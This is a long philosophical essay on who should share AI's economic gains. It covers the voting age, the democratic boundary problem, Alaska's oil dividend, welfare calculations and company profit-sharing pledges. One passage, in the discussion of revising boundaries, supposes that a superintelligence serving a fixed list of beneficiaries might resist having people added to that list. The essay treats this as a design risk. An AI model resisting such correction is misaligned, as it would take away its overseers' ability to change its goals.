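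## Accepted institutions that rest on arbitrary lines

People who defend a boundary around AI's beneficiaries can also point to arbitrary lines that nearly everyone accepts. Nobody can prove that 18 is the right voting age. Wars, royal marriages and treaties set most of Europe's borders, and hardly any nation began with a vote on who belonged to it. Yet most people think parliaments elected under these rules have the right to pass laws. Perhaps a fund for American citizens could be legitimate too, even if nobody can justify drawing the line there.

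This argument from analogy refutes the claim that arbitrary lines are always illegitimate. To justify a boundary around AI's beneficiaries, its defenders also have to show that the boundary shares whatever makes the voting age acceptable. People have put up with many unacceptable lines. Swiss men, for example, kept women out of federal elections until 1971. Acceptance is also poor evidence when it comes from the people inside the line. Goodin (2024), in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, points out that voters weaken their own votes by giving the vote to others, and that the middle-class men who gained it in Britain in 1832 did little to extend it. Members of a fund that pays equal dividends have the same motive to keep others out.

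### The voting age

The voting age is the defenders' best example, largely because the exclusion is temporary. In a country of steady size where everyone lives to 80, a voting age of 18 means that 22.5% of the population can't vote at any given time. A law that banned 22.5% of people from voting for life, based on the first letter of their surnames, would exclude just as many people from each election. But under the voting age, everyone waits 18 years and can then vote for the remaining 62.

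This defence works only because elections recur. Britain held its referendum on leaving the European Union once, in 2016, so a girl who turned 18 the next day never got a vote on it. By contrast, under Sam Altman's proposed payments to every adult American, a toddler in Ohio would have waited about 16 years and then received money every year. A one-time handout of shares, or a one-time choice of whose interests a superintelligence will serve, would be more like the referendum.

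Most of those outside the AI boundaries can't get inside them by waiting. A pig never becomes human, and the programmer in Nairobi is unlikely to become American. The United States naturalised about 800,000 people in 2024, or roughly one in every 10,000 non-Americans.

The voting age has another merit, which does carry over to some extent. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, describes age as an approximation of the knowledge and rationality that voters need. Officials could test for these directly, but officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop black people from voting. An age rule leaves officials nothing to decide, so a crude rule can protect people from arbitrary power better than a more accurate one would. Citizenship has some of the same advantage, since the American government can check it against existing records, while hundreds of millions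 of people around the world have no official proof of who they are. That is a good reason to give a fund a simple rule, but it doesn't make up for excluding someone the fund ought to benefit.

The voting age also denies children a say in government, but they still get schools, vaccines and the protection of the courts. In many countries, the state spends more on a ten-year-old than on the child's parents. If a government had a rule that children's interests didn't count until they turned 18, few people would defend it on the grounds that children eventually grow up.

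### Why a people can't vote on who the people are

Electorates look like a more promising comparison, because there seems to be no democratic way to choose their members. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the *boundary problem* in 1983. Before people can vote, someone has to decide who may vote. Holding a vote on that question requires first deciding who may take part in that vote, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that democracy is a method for a group to make decisions and can't determine who is in the group.

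Arrhenius illustrates the problem with the 1998 Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland. Voters in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland approved it in referendums, while the British government acted for the people of Great Britain. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, and an Irish nationalist would have regarded that electorate as rigged, though both could be sincere democrats. Similarly, only city residents could vote in Stockholm's referendum on congestion charges, though many people from the suburbs drove in to work.

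The economist Joseph Schumpeter concluded that every people must define itself, even if it excludes some of its members by race or sex. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, reports Robert Dahl's reply that, on this view, Britain would have counted as a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in 20 could vote. Dahl was right to find this absurd. Even if no vote can settle who belongs to the electorate, some answers are much worse than others.

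People can judge a list of beneficiaries by who needs the money, who helped to produce it and who bore the risks, regardless of who drew up the list. Parents, for example, can divide a meal fairly without asking the baby. Whelan's regress arises because voters would have to decide who counts as a voter, whereas beneficiaries don't have to decide anything. A defender of a citizens-only AI fund therefore can't use his argument to claim that, since no neutral procedure can pick the beneficiaries, one list is as good as another.

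The regress comes back if someone says that a fund is fair because the people approved it. If 90% of American voters supported a fund for Americans, the programmer in Nairobi would learn only that the people who stood to get the money had voted to get it. Arrhenius gives a grimmer example in an early draft, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. The US government plans a nuclear test and asks its citizens whether to hold it over the Nevada desert, where the fallout would kill Americans, or near the border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. Americans vote for the border. If a state's territory settles who should vote, the decision is fully democratic.

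### From having a say to getting a benefit

The best-known solution to the boundary problem is the *all-affected principle*, the principle that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). By this principle, the Mexicans should have had a vote on the nuclear test.

Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone whom any possible outcome of a decision might affect should have a vote on it. Suppose a town can afford either a bridge or a clinic. If it builds the bridge, the most obvious effects are on people who cross the river, but the patients who would have used the clinic also have a stake in the choice. Looking only at what the town ends up doing would miss some of the people with a stake. Goodin concluded that an ideal system would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything", wherever the decision was made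 (quoted in Lagerspetz 2015, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*). He accepted that this was impractical and suggested looking for the nearest workable arrangement.

Lagerspetz objects that including too many people can be as bad as including too few. Suppose a decision matters to 1,000 people, and a million others can also vote on it. Goodin thought the million would do no harm, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that people often vote from prejudice, or from a wish to run other people's lives. If a slight prejudice led 50.1% of the million to vote one way, that side would lead by 2,000 votes, enough to defeat the 1,000 even if they all voted the other way.

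This is a good objection to a global electorate, but not to a global list of beneficiaries. Adding a million people to a vaccine programme doesn't let them outvote the existing patients. It may make the programme more expensive, but that is a different and often smaller problem. Lagerspetz also says that the all-affected principle can't cover future generations because they can't take part in today's decisions, but people born in 2100 can still benefit from an AI fund that saves some of its money.

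The case for keeping electorates within states has similar limits. Song argues that democracy needs people who can influence decisions as equals, and that this requires *solidarity*, meaning that they care about each other's interests for their own sake. They have to listen to their opponents and sometimes give way, trusting that their opponents will do the same next time. She thinks a global electorate would be too big for this, and one that changed with every decision would be too unstable. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, reaches a similar view. He admits that the exact shapes of existing states are somewhat arbitrary, but says they are justified because the states now contain people who can live together as political equals. Where they don't, as in some deeply divided societies, he would consider moving the borders.

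These are serious reasons for limiting who votes together, but few of them apply to who benefits. A patient in Kenya and a patient in Ohio can take the same medicine without trusting each other or sharing a language. One reason that does apply is the need for solidarity, since, as Song notes, people with good incomes are unlikely to support food stamps or public medical care out of self-interest alone. If voters would pay for an AI dividend for their compatriots but not for foreigners, a national dividend might be the only one available. That argument is stronger for schemes funded by general taxation than for Sanders's fund, which would take its stock from a few companies.

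In his 2024 chapter, Goodin explains why geography used to be a reasonable basis for an electorate. Neighbours dealt with each other more often than with strangers, about more things and with deeper effects, and they were more certain to meet again. In Japan just before Commodore Perry arrived in 1853, giving everyone nearby a vote would have included nearly everyone the government affected. Goodin thinks proximity was only ever a proxy for these facts and has become a poor one. It is an especially poor proxy for AI, because a company in San Francisco may have more to do with a programmer in Nairobi who uses its model all day than with a retired man across the street who has never used it.

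The standard objection to the all-affected principle shows the most important difference between votes and benefits. A professor's job may change an applicant's life, but nobody thinks applicants should sit on the hiring committee. Miller infers that people affected by a decision are generally entitled to have their interests considered, which usually doesn't require a vote. This is a sensible defense of a limited electorate, but it doesn't support limiting who benefits from AI. It justifies denying Kenyans a vote in American elections on the condition that Americans still take Kenyans' interests into account. Someone who defends a superintelligence that benefits only citizens therefore can't cite the electorate as a precedent for giving those interests no weight.

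An institution can consider people's interests without giving them anything. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) points out that a hiring committee should treat applicants fairly and professionally but shouldn't give the job to whoever would gain most from it, because the purpose of hiring is to find a good teacher and researcher. Likewise, an AI fund that exists to retrain American call-centre workers could turn away a Kenyan without ignoring her interests. But the fund would need a purpose of that sort, and "American citizens should have the money" doesn't provide one because it only restates who gets the money.

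A democrat can also accept an arbitrary electorate but restrict what it may do. On this view, any group may run its affairs together provided it doesn't harm outsiders, who might need a vote only if the group can't avoid harming them. This carries over fairly well to benefits, and it favours the defenders more than the other positions do. An American dividend doesn't make anyone in Nairobi poorer, but the AI companies behind it may put someone there out of work or expose the girl in Azerbaijan to a catastrophe. A country that relied on this principle would have to prevent or compensate for such harms before it could keep the rest of the gains.

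Valentini doubts that any single principle can settle who should decide. She tests the proposed principles on two votes in 2016 from which she was excluded as an Italian living in Britain. The American presidential election probably mattered more to her than the referendum on leaving the European Union, but her exclusion from the referendum troubled her more, for two reasons. First, Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, whereas an American election open to the whole world would be unworkable. Second, she had moved to Britain on the understanding that her European rights would last, so it seemed to her that Britain was changing the terms of a deal without consulting the other side. She grants that the second reason is open to dispute, since every member state had a right to leave.

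Both reasons also matter for benefits. The first often favours wider inclusion, because publishing a vaccine recipe for everyone is much easier than holding a world election. The second gives weight to promises. AI companies that recruited staff and won goodwill by saying they would benefit humanity would be changing the terms of that support if they later served only one country.

### Alaska's oil dividend

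Alaska has already had to decide who should share a windfall. In 1967 prospectors found a huge oil field on state land at Prudhoe Bay. The state's budget was $124 million in 1969, before the oil money arrived. In the 1981 fiscal year, the state received $3.7 billion from oil. Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral income into a Permanent Fund. In 1980 the legislature decided to pay some of the fund's earnings to adult residents each year.

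The first payment was to be $50 for each year a person had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959, so someone who had been there the whole time would get $1,050. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled against the scheme.

Alaska had argued that larger payments for longer residence would encourage people to stay and to manage the fund prudently, because residents who expected newcomers to dilute their shares would press for quick, risky profits. Chief Justice Warren Burger answered that neither aim could justify paying people for the 21 years before the law existed. He added that newcomers were more likely than settled residents to leave, so a state that wanted to keep people should pay newcomers more.

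Alaska's remaining aim was to reward residents for their past contributions, which Burger held was not a legitimate purpose. He asked what would stop a state that could set dividends by length of residence from setting university fees or handing out government jobs the same way. He thought this would let states divide their citizens into "expanding numbers of permanent classes".

The word "permanent" matters because the Zobels could never have caught up. By the end of 1979, a resident since 1959 had 21 years of residency and the Zobels had two, a gap of 19 years, or $950. Twenty years later the gap would still have been 19 years, and it would have been worth more, since Alaska expected the dividend to be nearly four times as large by 1985.

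Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that the scheme was unconstitutional but thought Burger was wrong to condemn rewards for past contributions, since a state could reasonably reward people for years of volunteering, for example. She objected that Alaska's rule disadvantaged people who moved there from other states, and that it measured contributions badly, because a recent arrival might have done more for Alaska than someone born there. In his dissent, Justice William Rehnquist replied that the early residents had borne unusual costs and hardships and that the legislature was entitled to recognise them. O'Connor's argument is stronger. The rule would have paid the same to a man who spent the 1960s building schools and a man who spent them contributing nothing, and a state legislator had reminded his colleagues that Alaska couldn't have built its oil pipeline without newcomers.

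A rule that pays every resident the same amount avoids these objections, though it still leaves out everyone in the other 49 states. Burger distinguished Alaska's scheme from waiting periods, after which newcomers get the same benefits as everyone else. A short wait can show whether someone has really moved or came only to collect the money. Courts don't always uphold such waits, and the justices had previously rejected one-year waits for welfare and free medical care. But a newcomer who waits a year for an annual dividend misses one payment and then gets the same amount as lifelong residents.

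Alaska soon changed its rules along these lines. In 1982 it paid $1,000 to each eligible resident, including children. It also had a bonus for residents over 65 who had lived in the state for 25 years, since before statehood. In *Schafer v. Vest*, the Alaska Supreme Court applied the *Zobel* ruling to this bonus, and the state then required only one year of residence, according to an Alaska Legislature file.

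### What makes an arbitrary line tolerable

A woman in Dallas gets nothing from Alaska's fund, and hardly anyone thinks Alaska wrongs her. She can move to Anchorage and qualify after a while. The dividend is a modest sum for most Americans, and Alaskans can change the rules if they turn out badly. Texas also has its own oil revenue, and schools and courts that serve her. These four features also explain much of why the voting age is tolerable, although being denied a vote isn't always a small loss.

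The Zobels' case suggests that the features can't simply be added up. Their first payments would have been only $950 smaller than the largest ones, they could vote for legislators who might change the law, and they could use every other public service. The gap was likely to grow in value, but even at the start they had a reasonable complaint, because they had no way to catch up with the longest-standing residents. A small loss can be insulting if it marks someone as a lesser member for life. The features also don't supply a reason for drawing the line. A state that paid an extra dollar to people with blue eyes, for example, would do little harm but would still owe everyone else an explanation.

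| Boundary | Can people outside get in? | Can people change the line later? | Who else protects those outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and owners | Yes, if they can buy shares or get hired | Owners can, and governments can tax them | Governments, if they can control the company |
| Citizens | Rarely | Legislators can, but outsiders don't elect them | Their own governments, some of which are very poor |
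| People now alive | Never if the list is closed, at birth if it grows | Only people already on the list can | Relatives, or savings set aside for them |
| Humans | Never | Only humans can | Humans who happen to care |

The table leaves out the size of the loss because that depends more on the benefit, and on who loses it, than on the boundary. A $1,000 dividend would be a pleasant bonus for an engineer in Austin, but it is almost half of Kenya's annual output per person. The stakes can therefore be large for people outside the boundary even when they are modest for those inside. If the benefit were a cure for ageing, the stakes would be large for everyone.

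The boundary around a company's owners is surprisingly easy to cross, since anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in a listed company. But the people who most need the benefits of AI are the least able to buy shares. If ordinary companies made ordinary profits from AI, taxes could deal with much of this problem. But if a company's AI became too powerful for any government to control, people outside the company would have nobody to protect them.

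The boundary around citizens most resembles a state border, and borders are a weaker precedent than the voting age. Few people can cross the borders of rich countries to live there, the stakes are enormous, and the governments of those kept out often can't make up the difference. This is why Carens compared citizenship to feudal privilege. Defenders of a citizens-only fund could cite the voting age, which almost everyone accepts in some form, but it works quite differently from the fund. Borders work in much the same way as the fund, but the fund's critics usually think borders are unfair too. Even someone who accepts Miller's defence of borders can ask why a fund needs one, since its recipients don't have to govern themselves together.

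Whether it is objectionable to limit AI's benefits to people now alive depends on whether the list stays open to people born later. A closed list is more objectionable than Alaska's scheme, which gave newcomers something. A list that admits everyone at birth is much more like the voting age, because everyone would eventually qualify. People not yet born would still need some protection until they joined.

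A boundary also becomes much harder to revise once it is built into a powerful AI. Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007 by changing the law, and Congress could extend an AI dividend to more people in the same way. But a superintelligence designed to serve a fixed list of people might resist additions to the list, since they would leave less for the people already on it. Before switching it on, the designers would have to make it accept such changes.

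The human boundary is the hardest to defend, because pigs can't join the group, ask anyone to change the rule, or turn to a government of their own. Its defenders can answer that people will look after them. James Mill made a similar argument about women in 1820, writing that they didn't need the vote because their fathers' or husbands' interests included theirs. Many women had good reason to disagree and, unlike pigs, could say so.

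## Judging a boundary by its effects

The United States bought Alaska from the Russian tsar in 1867, which is why a family in Anchorage gets Alaska's dividend and a family across the Bering Strait doesn't. Hardly anyone objects to the dividend on those grounds. Some people conclude from cases like this that who drew a boundary, and why, matters less than how people fare under it. On this view, a company that picked its AI's beneficiaries on a whim might do nothing wrong if the people it left out did well anyway, while even a carefully reasoned boundary would be unacceptable if it left the herder in South Sudan hungry.

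### Complaints, minimums and totals

To apply this view, someone has to decide what counts as faring well. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject every principle that would allow it. By this test, the person with the strongest objection to a boundary can reasonably reject it if there is an alternative to which nobody would object as strongly.

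Objections don't add up across people. Scanlon imagined that Jones, who works at a television station, is trapped under equipment that gives him painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought they should free him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has an objection as serious as Jones's.

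This test is easy to apply to an AI-designed vaccine. If a country keeps the recipe to itself, a child in Nairobi may die, even though sharing it would leave each person in the country almost no worse off. The child's parents can reasonably reject a rule that lets the country do this. But a Swiss banker can't reasonably reject a Kenyan fund that pays only Kenyans, because he hardly needs the money and they do.

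Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that what matters is whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. By this *sufficiency test*, a boundary is acceptable if everyone, including the people outside it, reaches a decent minimum. The result depends on where the minimum is set. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, adjusted for what money buys in each country, and about 800 million people live below it. Frankfurt meant much more than that by "enough", since he thought a person had enough when she could reasonably be content without more money.

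A *welfare sum* adds up everybody's gains and losses, and the best boundary is the one with the highest total. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, as O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, point out in their case for sharing AI profits. Economists often represent this by measuring welfare as the natural logarithm of income, so that doubling anyone's income adds the same amount. A payment *d* to someone with an income *y* then adds

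ln(1 + *d*/*y*)

### The dividend under the three tests

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would provide $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of the roughly 342 million people in the United States. Divided among the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, it would be about $42 each. The same amount could also pay $350 to each of the world's poorest billion people.

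The table compares these plans using incomes of $45,000 for each American, $1,000 for each of the poorest billion people, and $12,000 for each of the other 7 billion, all at market exchange rates. It leaves out the loss to the companies' shareholders because that is $350 billion in every case.

| Who gets the money | Payment | Gain for an American | Gain for one of the poorest billion | Total gain |
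|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | $1,020 | 0.022 | 0 | 7.7 million |
| Everyone alive | $42 | 0.001 | 0.041 | 66 million |
| The poorest billion | $350 | 0 | 0.300 | 300 million |

In the worldwide plan, the poorest billion people get only $42 billion in total, yet they gain about 41 million units, more than five times what Americans would gain from the whole $350 billion. When payments are small relative to income, ln(1 + *d*/*y*) is close to *d*/*y*, so a group's total gain is roughly the money it receives divided by the income of each member, however many members it has. The poorest billion get 12% of the money, but each dollar does 45 times as much good for them, so their gain is roughly 0.12 × 45 = 5.4 times the Americans' gain.

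Other reasonable assumptions don't change the order. Using the average income understates the American total, because poor Americans would gain most from a national dividend. If a tenth of Americans had $10,000 and the rest had about $49,000, the total would rise from 7.7 million to 9.7 million. Delivering $42 to someone with no bank account is also expensive, but the American plan would have the higher total only if less than $8 of each $42 arrived, even without counting the gains of the 7 billion people in between.

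The logarithm may understate the difference. In 2008, Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell used happiness surveys from more than 50 countries to estimate how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar shrinks as people get richer. By their figures, a dollar does about 120 times as much good for a person with $1,000 as for a person with $45,000. The three plans would tie only if a dollar did everyone equal good.

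A boundary around AI's owners does far worse. According to the U.S. Senate summary of Sanders's bill, the eight richest Americans, all of whom it calls AI oligarchs, together have more than $2.9 trillion. If they divided the $350 billion equally, each would get almost $44 billion and become about 12% richer. Their combined gain would be about 0.9 units, the same as 22 people on $1,000 a year would gain from $42 each. This ignores any good the eight might do by investing the money, but the investment would have to be extraordinary to close the gap.

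The worldwide dividend does less well under Scanlon's test than under the welfare sum. A typical American would lose about 0.02 if the worldwide plan replaced the American one, and a person on $1,000 would lose 0.04 from the opposite change, so the poorer person has the stronger complaint. But an American on $10,000 would lose 0.09 under the worldwide plan. If only the size of the loss matters, she can reject that plan, even though it produces much more total welfare. A defender of the plan could answer that someone with a tenth of her income has a more urgent claim, even to a smaller gain.

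Neither of them has as good a case against the third plan. The poor American would be about 0.1 worse off under it than under the national dividend, but a person on $1,000 would be at least 0.26 worse off under either of the other plans. On these numbers, a boundary around poor people does best on both tests. With a boundary around everyone alive, which sounds the fairest, most of the money goes to people who don't need it much.

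The sufficiency test also favours the third plan. The American dividend would lift nobody in South Sudan out of poverty, and $42 would lift only people who were already near the line. Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues estimated in 2025 that cash transfers could nearly end extreme poverty for about 0.3% of the world's output a year, even though officials don't know exactly who is poor. That is about $350 billion, which Sanders's fund could just about cover if it paid for nothing else.

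A dividend is only one of AI's effects, and for many people it may not be the largest. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a warning that new technologies harm poor countries in two ways, by reducing the value of cheap labour and by making it harder to substitute that labour for machines. Suppose AI takes a tenth of the income of a call-centre worker in Nairobi who earns $3,000. Her log income falls by 0.105, and a $42 dividend restores only 0.015. Someone who judges boundaries by their effects has to count her lost wages as well as her dividend.

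### When the gains are vast

At present a worldwide dividend requires a tradeoff, because $42 for a stranger means $980 less for an American. Bostrom and colleagues argue that this conflict could nearly vanish after superintelligence arrives. Many things people value, such as food, medicine and a comfortable home, matter less the more of them a person has. If the economy grew enough, a small fraction of it could provide these things for everyone.

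Bostrom and colleagues give the example of an economy in which 5% of output would provide every human with $40,000 a year and futuristic health care. When they wrote, the world had 7.6 billion people, and its output would have had to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, depending on how one adjusts for prices. With 8.3 billion people and output of about $120 trillion, the factor is now about 55 at market prices, or a little under six doublings. World output per person took about 35 years to double in the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, thinks output could double every year or even every month once machines can do everything a human mind can.

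They then suppose that a single state has become so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everyone on Earth an excellent life. The difference between giving 10% and 0.1% might not matter much, but the difference between 0.1% and nothing would be enormous. They therefore argue that, in a world of abundance, preventing generosity from falling to zero matters more than raising its average level. They call a guarantee of this minimal generosity *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

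Hibbard's formula shows how a weight of zero differs from a very small one. Suppose an AI divides income to maximise a weighted sum of people's welfare, where welfare is again the logarithm of income. It then gives people income in proportion to their weights. If Americans have a weight of 1 and everyone else has a weight of one thousandth, the programmer in Nairobi gets $45 when Americans get $45,000, which is terrible, but $40,000 when Americans get $40 million. If her weight is zero, she gets nothing however rich Americans become.

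The small weight would cost Americans very little. Non-Americans have about 23 times their numbers, so if each had one thousandth of an American's weight, they would together receive about 2.3% of total income. That is a strong argument against any boundary that gives outsiders no weight, and it applies to animals too. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people who like meat and only slightly about animals. While the country is poor, she allows factory farms because they make meat cheap. As it gets richer, her slight concern for animals eventually leads her to discourage the farms, which a planner with no such concern would never do.

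Sharing would be cheap, but that doesn't mean people will do it. Rich countries gave about 0.5% of their national income in foreign aid in the early 1960s and about 0.33% in 2024, although they had become roughly three times as rich per person. If past growth is any guide, abundance won't make people generous by itself. Bostrom and colleagues argue that someone should secure the small share in advance, and they don't claim that abundance would be enough.

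Abundance also doesn't help with everything people want. Growth can't make more beachfront in Malibu, and if one group has most of the political power, others have less. The argument also covers only values that people would have little objection to if they cost nothing. The slave owners in Arbital's example would object to freeing their artificial slaves even then. A very rich country could give everyone $40,000 a year, easily pass the sufficiency test, and still decide on its own how the rest of the world would live.

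### The Windfall Clause and what companies have promised since

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became historically large. They defined a windfall as annual profits of at least about 1% of the world's output. The clause was meant to secure a share of the profits before anyone knew who would have to pay it. A company could sign at little expected cost, since it would probably never earn that much.

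Their sample formula works like income tax. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. The total rises smoothly, so a company gains nothing by staying just under a threshold. Under their projected world output of $268 trillion in 2060, a company that earned $5 trillion in profit that year would owe about $488 billion.

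That is an enormous sum for one company, but split among 10 billion people it is only about $49 each. So even a windfall many times larger than any profit in history would not produce the abundance that Bostrom and colleagues describe. The money would do much more good if the distributor gave it to people who needed it.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the only company large enough to owe anything was the oil producer Saudi Aramco. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output. In its 2025 financial year, Apple earned about $133 billion before tax, slightly more than 0.1% of world output. Under the sample formula it would have owed around $160 million, which it could have paid without much difficulty.

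The clause was meant to send money across national boundaries, to people of many countries and cultures. O'Keefe and colleagues note that taxes, by contrast, mainly benefit the citizens of the state that collects them. They also gave companies selfish reasons to sign. Talented engineers like to work for firms that seem responsible, and a government might hesitate to seize a company that had promised part of its profits to citizens of other countries.

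Companies have since offered more money sooner, but several offers have a narrower boundary. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's planned fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to American citizens. By July the company was in early talks about a 5% stake for the US government, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reports that Sam Altman wanted other leading companies to give 5% too. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has committed 5% to its own fund but hasn't named the beneficiaries, and its seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth.

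If a 5% stake yields 5% of a company's profits, it is worth more than the sample Windfall Clause until those profits reach about 1.3% of world output, and less after that. In the 2060 example, the stake would yield $250 billion, about half as much as the clause. The newer pledges are therefore better for people who need help with ordinary disruption, but they prepare less well for the extreme concentration of wealth that worried O'Keefe and colleagues.

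### Whose effects count

All these calculations depend on a boundary. The table's last column adds up gains for all living humans. If an economist counted only Americans, the national dividend would produce 7.7 million units and the worldwide one about 0.3 million, a ratio of 24 to 1. If she counted pigs, she would have to ask whether each group would spend its money on more pork. A critic can therefore say that judging boundaries by their effects is circular, because the answer depends on whom one decided to count.

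The same problem affects the other tests. "Everyone has enough" needs a definition of "everyone". The reasonable-rejection test can't include a pig directly, because a pig can't reject a principle. Scanlon suggested that a trustee could object on behalf of a being that can't speak for itself, but someone would still have to decide which beings get trustees.

This objection shows that effects can't replace every other argument about boundaries. But the reasoning is only partly circular, because deciding whose interests to count is different from deciding who gets a share. Singer's reason for counting a being's interests was that it has some, and that reason doesn't depend on any fund. Someone can count everyone with interests and then ask which beneficiaries would produce the best results. Under the third plan in the table, for example, every human's gain counts equally, but only one in eight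 is paid.

Most defenders of national funds also accept that foreigners count for something, and then the dispute is about how much. Suppose an American official multiplies every compatriot's gain by *w* before adding it to the total. The national dividend beats the worldwide one only if

7.7*w* > 0.3*w* + 66

which requires *w* to be about 9. To prefer the national dividend to payments for the poorest billion, she would need a *w* of about 39. Many people think they may favour their compatriots, and nothing in the arithmetic refutes them. But someone who would be embarrassed to say that a Kenyan's gain matters one thirty-ninth as much as an American's can't defend the national dividend by its effects. She needs another reason, such as a special duty or a claim to the money.

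### Claims that don't depend on outcomes

A thief who steals $350 from an engineer in Austin and gives it to a family in South Sudan increases total welfare, but most people still think he has done something wrong. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about. He thought that if people acquired their property fairly and traded it freely, the result was just, however unequal.

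One of Nozick's examples is close to AI medicine. A researcher makes a cure for a disease from chemicals anyone can buy, and will sell it only on his own terms. Nozick thought this wronged nobody, because other people are no worse off than if he had never made it. But he thought the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, because people would have had the water without him.

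An AI company that invents a drug and leaves everyone else alone is like the researcher, though many people would still blame it for letting patients die when it could save them for pennies. If its machines also take over most paid work and it buys up the land and electricity that other people need, it is more like the owner of the water hole. People outside the boundary would then be worse off than if the company had never existed, so they would have a claim even under Nozick's theory.

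People whom a generous plan would leave out can also have entitlements. Suppose a company cheated a data worker in Nairobi of $500 in wages and then gave $42 to everyone alive. The total effect might be excellent, but the company would still owe her $500. If the girl in Azerbaijan is due compensation for the risk she bore, that is also a debt. A fund manager should pay these debts before asking how to do the most good with the rest of the money.

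Scanlon's test can account for this more easily than the welfare sum can, since "you promised me that money" is a reason to reject a principle. Once a legislature has met claims like that one, it can sensibly choose who gets the rest of its AI revenue by how much good the money would do.

### Good treatment that can stop

People outside a boundary may do well only because someone inside is kind. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid, and by March it had cancelled more than 80% of the programmes of USAID, the government's aid agency. Some of those programmes had supplied medicine to HIV patients for years. The patients had done well on aid that no one owed them, and when it stopped they had no vote in American elections and no right to appeal.

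Measuring people's welfare at a single moment misses this danger. Suppose an AI company pays everyone in the world $40,000 a year, but each year there is a 5% chance that a new board will end the payments. The payments then have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. A woman in Nairobi who quit her job because of the first check would be taking a serious risk, and so would a government that closed its own welfare offices.

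Companies can change their minds about sharing too. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it removed the caps and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's stock instead. The stock may be worth more than the original promise if profits are large, but if they are astronomical, the nonprofit will have given up most of the money the abundance argument is about. Two state attorneys general reviewed the change, but the rest of humanity, which the nonprofit exists to benefit, had no say.

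Anthropic chose a wholly owned company to hold its fund's shares because it wanted to be able to adjust how it gives. That flexibility could do a lot of good if AI affects workers in surprising ways, but it also makes the benefits insecure. Under the Windfall Clause, by contrast, a company would sign a contract with a separate distributor, which could sue if the company didn't pay. O’Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to start making small payments before any windfall, partly because a company that had already paid would find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

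Someone who judges boundaries by their effects can reply that insecurity is an effect. The woman's worry and her reluctance to leave her job lower her welfare, so a complete calculation would favour an enforceable right over a gift of the same size. This deals with most of the problem. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that part of it remains, because a slave whose master is reliably kind is still a slave, even if he never worries. Pettit seems right about people who live entirely at someone else's mercy, but it is less clear that a bonus of $42 a year puts anybody in that position.

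### Mistakes that last

Any calculation of effects depends on what people know when they make it. If Virginia's legislators had set up a fund in 1780 for everyone they thought mattered, they would have excluded enslaved people and thought the results excellent. Later generations could have changed the fund, but not if a machine had enforced its list of beneficiaries forever.

The harm from such a mistake grows with the life of the system. Suppose designers think there is a 10% chance that some group they leave out, such as digital minds, has interests that matter. If their successors would fix the mistake within 30 years, the expected period of wrongful exclusion is at most three years. If the system will run unchanged for 10,000 years, it is 1,000 years. An ordinary dividend law and a superintelligence's permanent goals could therefore have the same boundary and similar effects in the first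 year, but only the law might be acceptable.

Making every boundary easy to change would bring back the insecurity, because a future board that can add people to the list can perhaps remove them too. Under Germany's constitution, two-thirds majorities in both houses of parliament can amend most articles, but no majority may remove the protection of human dignity. An AI system could likewise guarantee a decent minimum to everyone on its list, forbid anyone to remove them, and let later generations add new members or change how it shares the rest.

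A list that only grows can be abused if people can manufacture new members. A company could run a trillion digital minds and claim a minimum income for each. Bostrom and colleagues point out that rich countries support children whose parents can't, and that they couldn't do this if parents could make any number of children at once. They suggest that anyone who creates a digital mind might first have to set aside enough money to give it a good life. The company could then add as many members as it could afford to support, and neither the new minds nor the existing members would have to live on less than the minimum.
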